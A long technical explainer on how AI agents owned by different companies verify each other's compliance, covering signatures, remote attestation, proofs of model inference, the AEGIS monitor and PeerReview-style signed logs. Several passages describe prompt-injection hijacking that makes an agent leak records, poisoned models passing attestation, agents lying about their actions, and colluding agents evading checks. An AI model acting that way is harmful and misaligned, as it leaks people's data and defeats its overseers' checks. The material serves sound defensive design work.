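# How AI agents check each other's compliance without a central auditor

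## What it means for agents to check each other without an auditor

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Agents that belong to different companies can delegate work to each other, trade and share data, and may have common rules about privacy, spending or the use of a shared resource. Compliance means keeping to such a rule. When no single party can inspect every agent, as in an ordinary audit, the agents have to judge each other from whatever evidence they can exchange. Collective assurance is the justified confidence about one agent or the whole group that comes from combining that evidence.

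Agents exchange attestations, which are signed statements about an agent's software, actions or results that others can check or weigh. The attester makes the statement, about itself or a peer, and the relying agent decides whether to believe it. Much of this vocabulary comes from computer security. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force document on how one machine reports its state to another, separates the attester from a verifier, which appraises the evidence, and a relying party, which acts on the appraisal. Among peers, one agent often acts as both verifier and relying party. *RFC 9334* also distinguishes trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system, so a relying agent controls only whether it trusts a peer.

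### Many owners and no common view

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can oversee the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Gaps in oversight first appear under federated governance, because each organisation's logs, identity systems and monitoring stop at its own boundary. A firm that knows everything about its own agent may still know almost nothing about the wider pattern the agent contributes to.

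*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a case in which a company's agent renews a cloud service by calling the provider's system. The provider sees a properly authenticated request and its effect on the provider's own machines, but not what the employee asked for, what limits the company set, or whether text the agent read along the way changed the task. The company can hand over its log, but then the provider is relying on the party whose account it wants to check.

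Delegation further limits what an agent can see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers an agent A that gives a task to B, which passes part of it to C. A has no contract with C, and B may not want A to know who C is. A can realistically get only B's signed report on C, so A has to judge how well B monitors C.

The common protocols for agents deal with communication and do not settle any of this. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardises how agents reach tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol covers how agents find each other and exchange tasks. Similarly, the certificates behind secure websites authenticate a domain without showing how its owner behaves.

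A central auditor would have to read every company's customer data and business dealings, and competitors under different national laws may not agree on anyone they would allow to do that. The auditor would also be a single target for bribery, hacking or a court order. In *Trust Without Trusting*, Kroehl (2026) raises a similar worry about any lone certifier, because people leave their posts, a blockchain can halt or censor, and somebody can seize a running service.

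Companies are mostly still preparing for this situation. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations had many agents but few deliberate connections between them.

### Seven agents and two rules

Suppose that seven companies each run one agent, A to G, and pool customer records to catch fraud. (The payments network Swift ran a 2025 trial with a similar aim among 13 banks, though according to Reid and colleagues the banks shared patterns and kept the customer data to themselves.) The seven agree on two rules:

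- **The consent rule.** No record goes to an outside service without the customer's consent.
- **The daily limit.** The group together sends out at most 100 records a day.

An outside service is any service that none of the seven companies runs, such as an address checker. Each agent sees only its own dealings, so when A passes a record to D, C does not know about it. If D then sends the record to the address checker, A may never find out.

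The daily limit applies to the group's total, so no agent can ensure compliance alone, although one agent could break the limit by itself by sending out 101 records. If every agent sends out 15 records, the total of 105 breaks the limit, but each agent's own log looks normal. Agent A knows that it sent 15, but it can't see whether the other six sent none or 600. The companies could replace the group rule with seven individual quotas of 14, which would cap the total at 98. But part of the allowance would go unused whenever one agent had 40 legitimate records to send and the others had hardly any, and somebody would still have to check the seven counts.

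The facts needed to check the consent rule are also split between agents, even though the rule seems to concern only one. D has the log of what it sent, and A, whose customer it was, has the consent form. If the customer withdrew consent at noon and D sent the customer's record at three, D's log and A's file may each look fine until someone compares them.

### Signatures, hashes and roots of trust

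A digital signature is a mark on a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. Verification fails if anyone alters the message, so a valid signature shows which key signed it and that it has not changed since. The message can still be false. If D sent out 40 records and signs the statement "I sent 12", the signature is valid. Li and Xia therefore separate authenticity (did this party issue the statement?) and integrity (has it changed?) from sufficiency (is it enough to support the decision at hand?). Signing still helps against liars, because D cannot easily deny later that it claimed to have sent 12.

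A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. With a good hash function, finding two files with the same hash is computationally impractical. A can hash its list of consents each morning and send the hash to the other six without showing them any names. If a dispute arises, A produces the list and everyone recomputes the hash, which won't match if A has edited the list. Hashes don't fully hide their contents, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match, so a careful designer adds a secret random value to the data before hashing it.

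Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents of different organisations, uses hashes in several ways. An agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, so nobody can pick an identifier at will. A hash of the agent's standing instructions lets a checker compare them with an approved version. A chain of hashes links the log entries, so a later edit to one entry is detectable.

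B can verify D's signature with D's public key, but B first needs a reason to think that the key belongs to D. If a certificate authority vouches for the key, B needs a reason to believe the authority. This chain ends at a root of trust, the component or party that a scheme must assume to be honest because nothing in the scheme checks it. In a computer, the root is often a piece of hardware or firmware that measures the next component before that component starts. A vulnerability in an underlying component can compromise the security mechanisms that rely on it, according to *Roots of Trust*, an overview from NIST, the US standards institute.

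### Proof, replay and testimony

Evidence about compliance comes in three kinds, which differ in how much the relying agent has to take on faith.

Anyone can check a proof, no matter who supplied it. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed governance system for agent economies, includes a simple case in which a service computes the hash of a document and the checker recomputes it. A zero-knowledge proof is more elaborate and establishes a fact about data without revealing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025), the checker receives hashes of the messages between two agents, a count of each type of message, and a proof that the counts follow from the messages, but never sees the contents. D could prove its daily count this way, but the proof wouldn't show that it covered every message D sent. Proofs also need a rule that can be stated exactly, such as "This record has a signed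 consent form" rather than "D handled the data responsibly."

A replayable record lets others redo the check. D keeps a log with the time, record number and consent reference of everything it sent out. B applies the consent rule to each line of the log, and C or anyone else who does the same must reach the same verdict. Kroehl builds a protocol on this idea, with admission rules that any party can recompute from published data. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stress in *AI Identity* that the same language model can give different outputs on the same input. B can therefore rerun the rule but cannot count on reproducing the reasoning that led D to act. Replaying the log also doesn't reveal a shipment that D left out of it.

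Testimony is a report that other agents can weigh but cannot check by recomputing anything. For example, B states that D asked it on Tuesday for records without consent. The relying agent can ask how reliable B has been, whether B gains from the accusation, and whether anyone else noticed the same thing, and then it has to decide whether to believe B.

A single message often mixes these kinds of evidence. When B signs a report that C did its subtask with a quality score of 0.87, the signature proves that the report was signed with B's key, while the score is testimony. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases for trust between agents, four of which are proof or testimony. Its "proof" category includes cryptographic proofs, tamper-evident logs, and hardware that signs a measurement of the software running on it. Self-descriptions, credentials and reputation are testimony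 from the agent itself, an issuer and a crowd, respectively. The other two bases restrain agents rather than provide evidence of their past conduct. Deposits that an agent can lose make misconduct costlier, and technical limits on what it can do contain the damage.

### Two ways of being partial

Nearly all evidence that one agent can offer another is partial, because it covers only some of an agent's actions or only part of the rule. Several partial reports can relate to each other in two ways.

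Reports are redundant when they concern the same act. Suppose B, C and D work on one case together, and B and C both see D send a record out. Their reports on that act are redundant, and they are useful because comparing them can reveal mistakes in either one. If three such observers are each wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases.

Complementary reports concern different acts or different conditions. The seven daily counts are complementary, and so are D's record of sending and A's record of consent. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large network router with many slots, which deserves trust only if every slot does. Voting cannot correct a false complementary report, because the other reports cover different things. If six agents truthfully report counts that add up to 88, the group is within the limit only if G sent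 12 or fewer, and the six true counts cannot show whether G's report of 12 is false. Errors also accumulate across complementary reports, whereas redundant reports would reduce them. If each of the seven counts is right nine times in ten, independently, all seven are right on only 48 per cent of days.

### Errors, lies and wrong verdicts

A mistaken agent follows the protocol but unintentionally reports something false. It may have read last week's consent list or confused two customers with the same name. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way. It can lie, fall silent, follow the protocol for months and then stop, or tell B that it sent 10 records while telling F that it sent 30. If it signed both of those messages, B and F can prove that it contradicted itself by comparing them.

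Hu and Rong make a similar distinction for language models between hallucination, in which a model inadvertently produces confident falsehoods, and deception. The two distinctions correspond only roughly, because "Byzantine" describes an agent's conduct, not its motive. An honest company's agent becomes Byzantine if an attacker slips instructions into a document it reads. Designers treat ordinary errors and Byzantine behavior separately because they can estimate error rates from past cases, whereas a Byzantine agent may falsify the one report where a falsehood does the most harm.

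Honest reporting is also separate from compliance. D might leak records and admit it, and E might follow every rule and still lie about D.

A wrong verdict is either a false accusation, which reports that a compliant agent broke the rule, or a false clearance, which reports that a non-compliant agent kept it. Either can come from error or malice. For example, one of the threats Tomašev and colleagues list is a client that reports failures that never happened to ruin a competitor's reputation. Guarding against one kind of wrong verdict tends to make the other more likely. If one accusation is enough to expel an agent, any Byzantine member can get rid of a rival, but if expulsion takes four, D can keep leaking even though three honest peers can see it.

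### What everyone still trusts

"No central auditor" is a matter of degree, because a scheme can remove the party that reads everyone's records and still have all its members depend on something else. It is therefore important to ask what everyone in a scheme still trusts.

Proposals differ in what they leave to a central party. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a public registry of the companies behind AI agents and their keys, in which the state, or an authority it designates, is the root of trust. That body vouches for identity but does not inspect anyone's daily conduct. In Kroehl's system, anyone with an issuer's key can check a signed item, but one organisation runs the registry. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* keeps message contents private but still needs setup data from a trusted authority. In many proof systems of this family, whoever generates such data can forge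 proofs if they secretly keep the random values used to make it.

Nguyen and Husain go further and drop the shared root. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which can certify only that organisation's agents, and the members agree to accept one another's authorities. This mostly shifts trust from the shared root to the individual organisations. When B checks that D is running its approved instructions, the approved version is the one D's own company registered, so the check would pass even if that company had approved instructions to leak data.

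If the seven companies adopt such a design, they still share a list of whose certificates count, and whoever can alter that list can add an eighth agent, or several that secretly belong to one owner. They also share a definition of "outside service", which one company may read as excluding its own cloud provider. If they work in different time zones, they have to agree on when the day begins. Otherwise, a burst of 150 records around midnight can violate the daily limit by one company's clock but comply by another's, because the second clock splits the burst across two days.

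## Proofs an agent can give about its own software and computation

Agent A can try to prove to B that it runs certain software and that a certain output came from a certain model. For either proof, B has to trust some hardware or some mathematics instead of A's word. Both kinds of proof now work for large language models. The least demanding methods add a few per cent to the computation needed to run the model, and the most demanding require dozens of times as much. None of them proves on its own that A obeyed the consent rule.

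### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to a distant party what software it started. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from the operating system and from whoever operates the machine. Some processors protect a small part of one program, others protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chip that runs a language model. Suppose A's company puts the entire agent into a protected virtual machine: the agent program, its standing instructions, the model, and a guard program that checks for a consent form before a record leaves. B can then check A in four steps.

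1. While the virtual machine starts, the hardware or firmware hashes each component before running it and folds the result into a running value, m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component)). H is the hash function, and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The final value, the measurement, depends on every component and on their order.
2. B sends A a challenge, which is a random number that B has never used before.
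3. The hardware signs a statement called a quote. It contains the measurement, B's random number, the firmware version, and the hash of a public key that A's software created inside the protected environment. The chip maker has certified the signing key.
4. B verifies the signature and the maker's certificate, checks that the random number is its own and that the firmware has no known holes, and compares the measurement with reference values, which are the measurements of software that B accepts.

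Without the challenge, A could send a quote made last month, before its company removed the guard. A could still keep the approved software on one machine, forward B's challenge there, and handle the actual records on another, so the quote also contains a public key. B can use this key to encrypt its messages so that only the measured software can read them.

In mutual attestation, A checks B in the same way before handing over any records. Each agent contributes its own random number, and both quotes refer to the same encrypted connection. Seven agents make 21 pairs, so a full round takes 42 checks. The companies may own different hardware. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, a system that lets protected environments on Intel and AMD processors attest to each other without shared infrastructure. Each side then has to trust the other's chip maker as well as its own.

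In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) list the assumptions behind such a scheme. The hardware must work as specified, the measured code must be code that the relying agent wants to trust, the cryptography must hold, and the verifier must do its checks properly. The hardware assumption makes the chip maker a root of trust for all seven companies. It is also harder to rely on here than in ordinary cloud computing, where the technology protects a customer from the operator of a rented machine. A's company may own the machine that A runs on, so the party that B wants to check has physical access to it. Researchers have published physical attacks that extract secrets from attestation hardware, and Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a residual risk.

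A measurement is meaningful to B only if B can connect it to a program, so B has to read the guard's source code and A's instructions, build the program itself and get the same hash. Reading the code doesn't help with the model, though, since nobody can tell what a network will do by reading its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training will still pass attestation and run faithfully, with the effects of the poisoning intact.

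Remote attestation, however, adds little computational overhead. In benchmarks that Forough and colleagues cite, protection on the H100 reduced throughput by 4 to 8 per cent, and by less when the chip processed larger batches.

For the consent rule, a valid quote shows that A started with the approved guard. It doesn't show how A handled any particular record, and it may not cover the data that the guard consults. An operator can sometimes restore a protected machine from an older snapshot, which would bring back yesterday's consent list along with the approved software. A would then pass B's check and still send the record of a customer who withdrew consent this morning. Preventing this requires another mechanism, such as a counter that can only go up.

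### Running the model again

Suppose A's guard asks a language model whether each consent form covers the planned use. B may want evidence of which model produced one of those answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the usual reason: someone along the way may have substituted another model to save money, and the text of a response doesn't reliably show which model wrote it. A's company could likewise run a cheaper model than the careful one it advertises.

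In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) states the problem as showing that y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, W the weights, x the prompt, and r the random seed that decides between likely next words. A must have committed to W beforehand, for instance by publishing a hash, and must not choose r itself. If A chose r, it could try different seeds until the model answered "covered".

The most direct check is for B to run the model again with W, x and r. B then doesn't have to trust anyone else's computation. However, this takes roughly as much computation as the original run, and B needs the weights and a readable copy of the customer's form.

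Two machines can run the same neural network correctly and still get different results. Computers round the numbers in a neural network after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order can change with the software and with the number of requests that a machine handles at once. Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which word the network picks, and then every later word may differ too. B will make false accusations if it insists on identical text, but it may give false clearances if it tolerates differences. The companies can avoid this problem by agreeing on software that fixes the order of every operation.

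Refereed delegation, which lets a judge with little computing power settle a dispute about a long computation, also depends on such agreement. Suppose A and B run the model on the same form, hash the state of their computation after every step, and get different answers. C, the judge, asks both for their hash at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the error must be in the second half, and otherwise in the first. C keeps halving the disputed section until A and B agree on the state before one step but disagree on the state after it, and then C performs that step itself. This takes about log₂ N rounds for a computation of N steps, or about 20 rounds for a million steps.

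C can find out who is wrong without running the model, but at least two others have to run it in full and hash their work as they go. C also has to be an honest judge. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that Verde, a system of this type, needs at least one honest replica. If A and B collude and report the same false answer, no dispute reaches C. Any of the other agents could still rerun the model and object if it has the weights and A is willing to show it the form.

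### Fingerprints and random openings

A can record a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce each word, so that a rerun can pass despite ordinary rounding differences. In a method called TOPLOC, the machine that runs the model hashes selected features of the activations. A checker with the same model recomputes the activations and accepts if the two sets are close enough. Checking is faster than the original run because the checker has the finished text and can process all the words at once instead of generating them one by one.

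The result is statistical evidence that a particular model processed a particular text. B doesn't have to trust A's hardware, but it must trust the tolerance, which somebody must set by measuring how much results differ between machines running the model correctly. Song groups TOPLOC with *DiFR* (2025), another way to verify a model's output despite numerical differences, and observes that such methods work when the checker has the weights, the readable prompt and the seed. Customers of a closed commercial model can't use them because they lack what the provider keeps hidden, such as the weights. Our seven companies could use these methods more easily if they all ran the same open-weight model, though A would still have to show B the consent form.

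*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that lets B check A's computation without rerunning it. A commits to all the activations with a tree of hashes, then reveals only those along randomly chosen paths through the network, together with the weights needed to recompute them. On Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. A large change, such as using a different model, is likely to show up on the sampled paths, but B can miss a small change elsewhere because it never checks most of the network.

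### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of the whole run needs neither a second run nor a tolerance. A turns the run into a very large system of equations between whole numbers and commits to all the values in it. A then has to show that a random combination of the equations holds, and it could not predict that combination when it committed. If even one equation is false, the combination almost certainly fails. For Sable, Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, an upper bound on the chance that a false proof is accepted. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the values, so A could convince B without revealing the customer's form or the model's weights.

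For speed, Sable does its arithmetic modulo a prime of about two billion, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. An equation can then hold modulo the prime but be false for the actual numbers, just as 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A cheating prover could exploit this, so Solberg adds bounds that keep every quantity too small to wrap.

These proofs were very slow until recently. *DiFR* cites a 2025 compiler by Chen and colleagues that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) on Llama-2-7B. Two systems from November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve and Sable, are far faster. The FlashProve figures below come from Solberg's comparison. The times were measured on different hardware, so they show only orders of magnitude.

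| Method | Source | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | 388.3 s | 183 kB | One whole run |
| Random openings | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 ms to commit | 3.4 MB | A few paths through the run |
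| FlashProve | Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB | By default, one next token |
| Sable | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | The whole reply |

Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. Pogorelec (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The ratios are not directly comparable, because Solberg's baseline is the speed of Sable's own integer version of the model, while Song reports that FlashProve's baseline is an optimised floating-point server.

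At low volume, even an overhead of 50 is affordable. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Proving 100 consent checks of that length each day would cost A $6.40 a day and occupy one graphics chip for about two and a half hours. B would need 19 seconds on one processor core to check each proof. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so B could learn something about the form from them. FlashProve hides the weights, but it doesn't prove that a reply is complete. If the model wrote "Covered, but only for fraud checks", A could cut the reply to "Covered", and the proof would still verify.

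The proofs in both systems also cover a whole-number version of the model, so A must run that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions. The loss in quality is smaller than this suggests, because many positions have several good continuations. On two of the newer Qwen3 models, the whole-number version scored within 1.7 points of the original on the two standard tests that Solberg used, which cover general knowledge and school mathematics.

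Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves that randomly sampled parts of the run were within rounding error. If a share σ of the work is bad, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. By default, FlashProve-Next guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are bad. This is reasonable against a provider that swaps models to save money, since nearly everything it computes will be wrong. It is a poor fit for the consent rule, where one word can matter. If A changes a single token in a 200-token answer, turning a refusal into a permission, 105 samples would miss the change 59 per cent of the time by the same formula. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. The method also still requires a lot of computation. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion weights, took 450.2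 seconds of graphics-chip time.

With a full proof, B has to trust only the cryptography and whoever confirms that the committed weights belong to the approved model, not any chip maker or other agent. For an open-weight model, B can confirm this itself by recomputing the commitment. B learns that the approved model, given this form, answered "covered". But the form may be forged or out of date, and A may have ignored the answer.

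A could instead prove directly that it followed the rule, without proving anything about the language model's computation. It would commit to a list of the records it sent out and prove in zero knowledge that each one has a consent form with a valid signature. Checking signatures takes far less computation than running a language model. B would still need to know that the list is complete, which requires a log that other agents can inspect.

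### From software to conduct

An agent can commit a violation even when all its proofs are valid. Otsuka and colleagues describe an agent that someone hijacks mid-session with instructions hidden in a document. The protected environment runs the hijacked agent correctly, the hash of the model matches, the credentials are valid, and a zero-knowledge proof correctly shows that the agent was authorised to open the database it is now stealing from. In A's case, the hidden instruction might be a line in a customer's file stating that all customers have agreed to an address check. A's model would treat this as true and send the records out.

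An answer can also have a valid proof and be wrong because of an honest error. If A's model reads consent forms correctly 99 times in 100, A can produce valid proofs for 1,000 answers, and about ten of those answers will be wrong. The proofs establish that the model ran, but someone has to test the model to find out how accurately it reads consent forms.

A's company can narrow the gap by moving the rule out of the model and into a small program with no discretion. Forough and colleagues describe an agent platform called Omega that checks a written policy inside the protected environment before any tool call goes ahead. A could have a similar gate. Only the gate would hold the password for the address checker, and it would release a record only if it found a signed form naming that customer and that service. If a hijacked model tried to send a record through the gate without consent, the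 gate would block it. A quote that covers the gate would therefore be evidence about conduct, specifically that no record went through this gate without a matching form.

However, the gate has to detect records, and it may let a customer's details through if the model rewrites them as a casual note. The gate also has to be the only way for data to leave.

### AEGIS: attesting what the agent did

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) present AEGIS, which attests to an agent's actions as well as its software. They built it for supercomputing centres, where agents working for many users share machines and storage. They are concerned with attackers who hijack an authorised agent and use it to smuggle out data, for instance inside its encrypted requests to a language model.

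AEGIS gives each agent a profile of permitted behaviour based on its authorised job: which files it may read, which addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools it may use, and whether it may exchange data with other agents. A user can write the profile by hand, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the job description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so that nobody can swap in a laxer one. A collector on each machine then uses probes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to record when the agent opens files, reads, writes, makes connections, sends data or starts programs. Every second, the collector signs a bundle of these observations and sends it to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile and can slow, suspend or end the job. The verifier also raises an alert when one agent writes to a location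 and another reads from it shortly afterwards.

Li and colleagues staged four attacks on a 256-core machine. The attacks used instructions hidden in shared files, instructions that another user's job left in a temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents that passed data between them. AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials, typically after half a second, which is as fast as the design allows because the attacks started midway through the one-second reporting interval. By then the agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is very little scientific data, but 519 bytes can hold a customer's name, address and date of birth, so A could break the consent rule before anyone stopped it.

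Li and colleagues also ran recorded versions of the attacks through simpler defences. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four, and software that analysed each agent separately caught none. When they switched off AEGIS's four specialised checks one at a time, AEGIS missed only the attack that each check was for. With all four off, it missed all four attacks. One of the checks is a list of known attack phrases, which is off by default and which, by their own argument, attackers can evade by rewording. Since each attack had a check to match it, the tests show little about how AEGIS would handle an attack its designers had not anticipated.

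There were no false alarms in six legitimate workflows totalling 42 actions. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions were independent, a true false-alarm rate of almost 7 per cent would still produce no false alarms in 42 actions one time in twenty. The verifier used only about 0.04 per cent of processor time, although the probes slowed programs that just opened or read files by 24 to 28 per cent.

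What AEGIS could show about A depends on A's job. If A needs no outside services, its profile can list the other six agents as the only permitted contacts, and bundles that record no other connections show that this machine sent no records outside. This shows the machine followed the consent rule, without anyone reading a consent form. If A's job includes using the address checker, the bundles show when A contacted it and how many bytes it sent. They don't show whose record was sent, because the traffic is encrypted, so A would also need the gate.

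AEGIS assumes that one institution runs the machines, the kernel and the verifier, and the seven companies have no such institution. They could replace the verifier fairly easily, because comparing a bundle with a profile is mechanical and B could check A's bundles. The collector is harder to replace because it would run on a machine that A's company controls, and a company that can alter the kernel can make the collector miss anything. B would therefore need a hardware quote covering the kernel and the collector before it could rely on the bundles, which makes the chip maker a root of trust again. B also could not reproduce the alert about agents passing data to each other on its own, since that requires bundles from both agents.

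All of this evidence covers only the measured environment. If A's company copies a record to an ordinary server and sends it out from there, or an employee emails it, A's quotes, proofs and bundles remain valid. A's evidence also doesn't cover what D does with a record it receives from A.

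## Signed logs and the peers that inspect them

A's proofs cover only its own machine, but its interactions with the other six agents also leave traces on theirs. When A sends D a record, D also has the message, and each can hold the other's signature for it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that uses such traces to check agents in networks whose computers belong to different owners. Each agent keeps a log of its messages, and several peers, called its witnesses, inspect the log. The system needs no special hardware or central auditor.

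### Inside PeerReview

D's log is a numbered list of everything that D has sent and received. Entry k has a sequence number s_k, a type t_k (such as "sent" or "received") and content c_k. D computes a hash for it that also covers the previous hash:

h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash. D signs the pair (s_k, h_k). This signature, which Haeberlen and colleagues call an authenticator, commits D to entry k and all earlier entries.

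1. D logs each message before sending it and attaches an authenticator. The recipient, say B, logs the message too and returns an acknowledgement with an authenticator of its own. D can't log a message that B never sent, because a "received" entry must contain B's authenticator.
2. B forwards D's authenticator to D's witnesses. Each witness regularly takes the oldest and newest authenticators it has, asks D for all the entries between them, and checks that the hashes match every authenticator in that range.
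3. The witness starts its own copy of the software that D is supposed to run, feeds it the inputs from D's log, and compares the outputs with those that D logged.
4. If D doesn't acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the agent that is waiting sends a challenge to D's witnesses, who pass it on to D.
5. All agents regularly collect evidence and open challenges from the witnesses of the agents they deal with.

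If D tells B that it sent out 10 records and tells F that it sent out 30, PeerReview catches D even if B and F never compare the two statements. If D keeps two logs that share a beginning and then split, one for each statement, D's witnesses still receive the authenticators it gave B and F, and no single chain of entries can match both. If D puts both statements in one log, the replay shows that the proper software would not have produced them.

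Each agent classes a peer as trusted, suspected or exposed. A peer is exposed if the agent has proof that the peer broke the protocol, and suspected if it has left a challenge unanswered. Otherwise it is trusted. Suspicion ends when the peer answers, since the delay may only have been due to a slow network.

PeerReview guarantees completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that an agent that never acknowledges a correct agent's message ends up permanently suspected, and that if a violation affects a correct agent, every correct agent eventually exposes or permanently suspects some faulty agent involved. Accuracy means that no correct agent ever exposes another correct agent or suspects it permanently. The faulty agent identified under completeness may not be the one that first broke the protocol. If D breaks the protocol in a message to E, and E hides that message while acting on it, the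 other agents may only be able to expose E.

In one test, Haeberlen and colleagues had three machines in an email network deny that they held a stored item. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answers, although the user who had stored the item and the user who asked for it were never online at the same time. However, PeerReview detects faults only after they happen, so Haeberlen and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient where faults do irreversible damage. Leaking a customer record is one example, because the leak can't be undone.

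### Why a lying witness can do little harm

The evidence against an exposed agent is a log that the agent itself signed. The log either contradicts one of the agent's authenticators or is one that the proper software could not have produced. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2006), in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, call such evidence a signed confession.

Suppose C is a Byzantine witness that wants to get rid of D. If the group relied on testimony, C could claim that D leaked a record, and a few colluding agents could back it up. Under PeerReview, C has to produce a stretch of log that D signed and that fails the check, and B can repeat the check. C can't forge D's signature, so it can't frame D even if A, E, F and G all support the accusation. C can also send D pointless challenges, but D can answer them.

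C can still stay silent about violations it finds. A lying witness therefore cannot cause a false accusation, but it can help a violator be falsely cleared. One honest witness is enough to prevent that. This is why detection needs only f + 1 machines when f of them may be Byzantine, while masking their faults so that the group still acts correctly takes 3f + 1.

D is protected against false accusations only if its key stays secret and the witnesses replay its log with the same version of the reference software that D runs. A thief with the key could sign false evidence of misbehavior in D's name, and witnesses using a different version may expose D even though everyone is honest.

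### How many witnesses are enough

PeerReview can miss violations by a faulty agent if all its witnesses are faulty too. If 20 per cent of agents are faulty and each agent has four random witnesses, the chance that all four of an agent's witnesses are faulty is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Among 1,000 agents, the chance that at least one has only faulty witnesses is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^1000, or about 80 per cent. With eight witnesses per agent, that chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

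| Witnesses per agent | All bad for a given agent | All bad for at least one of 1,000 agents | All bad for at least one of the 200 bad agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16% | 80% | 27% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 0.00026% | 0.26% | 0.05% |

The last column is the one that matters for missed violations, since a compliant agent with four bad witnesses has nothing for them to cover up. Haeberlen and colleagues use the more cautious count over all N agents. If φ is the share of bad agents and P the acceptable chance that an all-bad set exists, the required number of witnesses is

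ψ = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − P)^(1/N)) / ln φ⌉

For φ = 0.2 and P = one in a million, 1,000 agents need 13 witnesses each, and a million agents need 18.

This calculation assumes that whether one witness is bad doesn't depend on whether the others are. Random assignment roughly meets that assumption if the number of bad agents is fixed and nobody can influence the draw. PeerReview's peer-to-peer version assigns each agent the witnesses whose identifiers are closest to its own, so agents must not be able to choose their identifiers. An attacker who learns the assignment could also bribe or hack the four witnesses of a particular agent. A shared fault is worse, because adding witnesses doesn't help. If a bug in common software turns all 1,000 agents bad one day in five, each agent is still bad 20 per cent of the time, but on those days all its witnesses are bad too.

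Our seven companies don't need a draw, because all six other agents can be D's witnesses. One honest agent among the six is then enough to expose any violation by D that affects an honest agent.

### What the checking costs

Haeberlen and colleagues measured the overhead on servers of the time. Signatures added about 1.5 milliseconds to each exchange of request and reply. With two witnesses per file server, throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. The servers almost reached full speed when requests came in short bursts and they postponed their audits. In the email system, five witnesses per machine raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and each log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour.

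The full guarantee scales badly because each agent needs as many witnesses as there may be bad agents, and message traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated a limit of about 130 machines on home internet connections if up to 10 per cent of the machines were bad. The estimate rose to over 10,000 when they accepted a one-in-a-million chance that a witness set would be entirely bad, and the same chance of missing a given violation.

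Logging takes AI agents little time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it. Replay takes a lot of computation if it includes the language model. If all seven agents witnessed each other, each would have to run its own model and redo the work of the other six.

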